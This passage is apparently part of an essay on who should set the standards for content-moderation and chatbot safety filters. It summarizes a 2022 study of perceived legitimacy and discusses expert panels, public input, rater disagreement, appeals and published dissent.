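Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested whether people care who makes a moderation decision. From 58 Facebook posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, they chose nine that had divided people in an earlier survey. They showed each of 93 US Facebook users four posts. For each post, they told participants whether the platform had removed it or left it up, and whether the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. The researchers had invented the decisions and assigned them at random.

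Participants answered five questions about each decision, including whether they trusted the process, thought it could be impartial and wanted Facebook to keep using it. On the combined score, which had a range of 20 points, expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms, 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.0 point higher than contractors. The difference between expert panels and contractors was not statistically significant.

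Agreement with the decision mattered much more. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people who agreed most strongly with an outcome than among those who disagreed most strongly. Each step on the five-point agreement scale corresponded to a 1.9-point increase, about the same as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel. One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the process had handled the decision, so some of this effect is unsurprising, but analyzing the questions separately gave consistent results. Expert panels seemed to raise the score by roughly the same amount whether or not people agreed with the outcome.

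At the end, participants compared the four processes directly. Some named more than one.

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but far fewer trusted it most. Pan and colleagues had expected juries to seem more legitimate than experts because they are more democratic, but 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet them well enough. Participants did like collective decisions, and 42% said in some form that groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals.

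The sample was small, 80% White and recruited through an online marketplace. The posts were unusually divisive, so agreement with the outcome probably mattered more than it would for ordinary content. Participants were bystanders, and people whose own posts a platform has removed might care more about how it reached the decision.

### Acceptance and authority

Pan and colleagues measured only perceived legitimacy, which their experiment shows can differ greatly from justified authority. Participants gave the expert panel higher ratings although it did not exist and its decisions were random. A company could similarly make a filter more acceptable by announcing a panel of distinguished advisers who have no power over it. An unpopular decision also does not prove that a process is illegitimate, since any decision on a divisive post will displease many people.

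A fair procedure does not always produce a better policy. A company might write an excellent policy on suicide without consulting anyone, and a fair vote might produce a dangerous one. When people can check a policy's results, as with a rule about drug dosages, those results can do more to justify it. When people disagree about what a good result is, as they often do about insults, the fairness of the procedure matters more.

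Majority rule is attractive because it gives everyone one vote and avoids deciding whose judgment is better. But a majority of raters is not a majority of the public, and nobody elected the raters. Even if the pool were perfectly representative, a minority that was always outvoted on the same kind of message would have a reasonable complaint. Raters who never meet also can't campaign to change the result, as voters in a democracy can.

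Experts have a stronger claim where the consequences are hard to see. Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent, publicly visible panel draft a platform's guidelines. But training can reveal a risk without settling how much of it users should bear, as the psychiatrists' disagreement about disclaimers shows. The public and experts could also share the work, as the title of *Chain of Alignment* (2024) suggests with the phrase "Integrating Public Will with Expert Intelligence". For example, the public might decide how to balance missed crises against needless interruptions, and clinicians might then write rules to achieve it.

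The people most exposed to a harm suffer its effects and may notice it when others do not, as the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree" suggests. This seems a good reason to give their judgments more weight. Doing so does not always favor a stricter filter, because blocking can also harm people. Black users may suffer most when a filter lets racist abuse through, and also when it wrongly flags African American English. Asking them only what the filter should catch would miss the second harm. They will also disagree with one another, so somebody still has to combine their views.

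Deployers have a claim to set the standard partly because they can be held responsible for what their chatbots say. Hoover and colleagues mention a case in which Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. Deployers also know what their product is for, and a medical service needs to allow anatomical terms that a children's game might block. There seems to be little reason for anyone else to decide whether a company's chatbot may offer discounts. The claim is weaker when the rule protects other people, because the deployer gains from pleasing its customers and may bear little of the harm. The target of a harassment campaign also can't escape it by switching to another chatbot, as a customer who dislikes a rule sometimes can.

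The main reason to involve the wider public is that people who have never used a chatbot still have an interest in whether it helps someone build weapons. A survey of 1,000 people, on prompts that the company selected, can inform a rule about this but cannot authorize it on everyone's behalf. An elected legislature has more authority to set such limits, but it could not write a rule for every kind of message, so deployers would still make many of the decisions.

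### Variation as an end in itself

Most methods that keep raters' disagreement do so because it is useful, for instance in improving calibration. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that this reason is too narrow. In their account, researchers first treated disagreement as noise and later as a signal that could improve a model. They want researchers to treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite a study of two datasets of people's preferences between AI replies, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were explained by error.

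If keeping the votes brings no measurable benefit, a developer who values disagreement only as a signal could discard them, while Xu, Santosh and Plank would want the developer to keep them. Their argument seems strongest as a claim that people whose values a system affects deserve to have their views recorded, even if this does not make the system more accurate. It is less clear that variation is valuable in itself, since there would be no reason to regret losing it if everyone came to agree that a certain slur was cruel.

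Some views arguably should carry no weight in a filter. If a developer averaged in the votes of the raters with racist beliefs in Sap and colleagues' study, for example, prejudice would help define abuse. A dataset can still record a view without letting it influence the filter. But a developer could dismiss any inconvenient opinion as unacceptable. An exclusion is easier to challenge when the developer gives a reason, such as that the votes deny a group equal standing, than when it quietly removes raters who often disagree with the rest. The developer could also publish how many votes it excluded and how many verdicts changed as a result.

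Preserving every view also leaves open what a shared filter should do with a message. An operator can add a warning or ask a moderator to review the message, but somebody eventually has to pass or block it. Xu, Santosh and Plank accept that many settings require a single decision and suggest preserving the disagreement in the reasoning behind it.

A further objection, that raters are hired to apply a policy rather than write it, is right when the rule is clear. Someone paid to apply a company's rule against harassment does not get a vote on that rule. When a rule is unclear, though, the raters' interpretations enter the training labels and become the standard the filter enforces. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which needs case law to settle unforeseen questions. Raters supply something like case law for a filter, but unlike judges they usually give no reasons, and the people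 affected cannot appeal to a higher court.

### Appeals and published dissent

Pan and colleagues suggest that experts hear appeals in the most controversial cases, especially when an algorithm makes the first decision. They note that Facebook's Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has mainly handled borderline cases and can recommend policy changes but not make them. Such a body can correct a misapplied rule, but it can do little for someone who thinks the rule itself is wrong.

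Appeals against a chatbot's filter would also be mostly about needless blocks. A user whose harmless question is blocked knows about it and can complain. When the filter passes instructions for harassing someone, the user who asked for them has no reason to appeal, and the victim does not know about the conversation. A developer that learned only from appeals might therefore loosen the filter too far. Reviewing a random sample of passed messages would help to correct this, but it would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

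Xu, Santosh and Plank point to courts, which issue binding rulings by majority vote but also record the minority's reasons, which later judges can draw on. A developer could likewise publish each contested rule with the share of people who opposed it, their arguments and the developer's reply. OpenAI did some of this when it released its survey data and explained why it had set aside popular proposals.

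Publishing a dissent does not help a person whose message the filter has already blocked, and separate dissents may not show that the same people are repeatedly overruled. Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much a minority group loses compared with having a system aligned to its own preferences. A developer could count how often a filter's decisions go against the majority view in each group, and how often the group would have preferred a stricter or more lenient decision.
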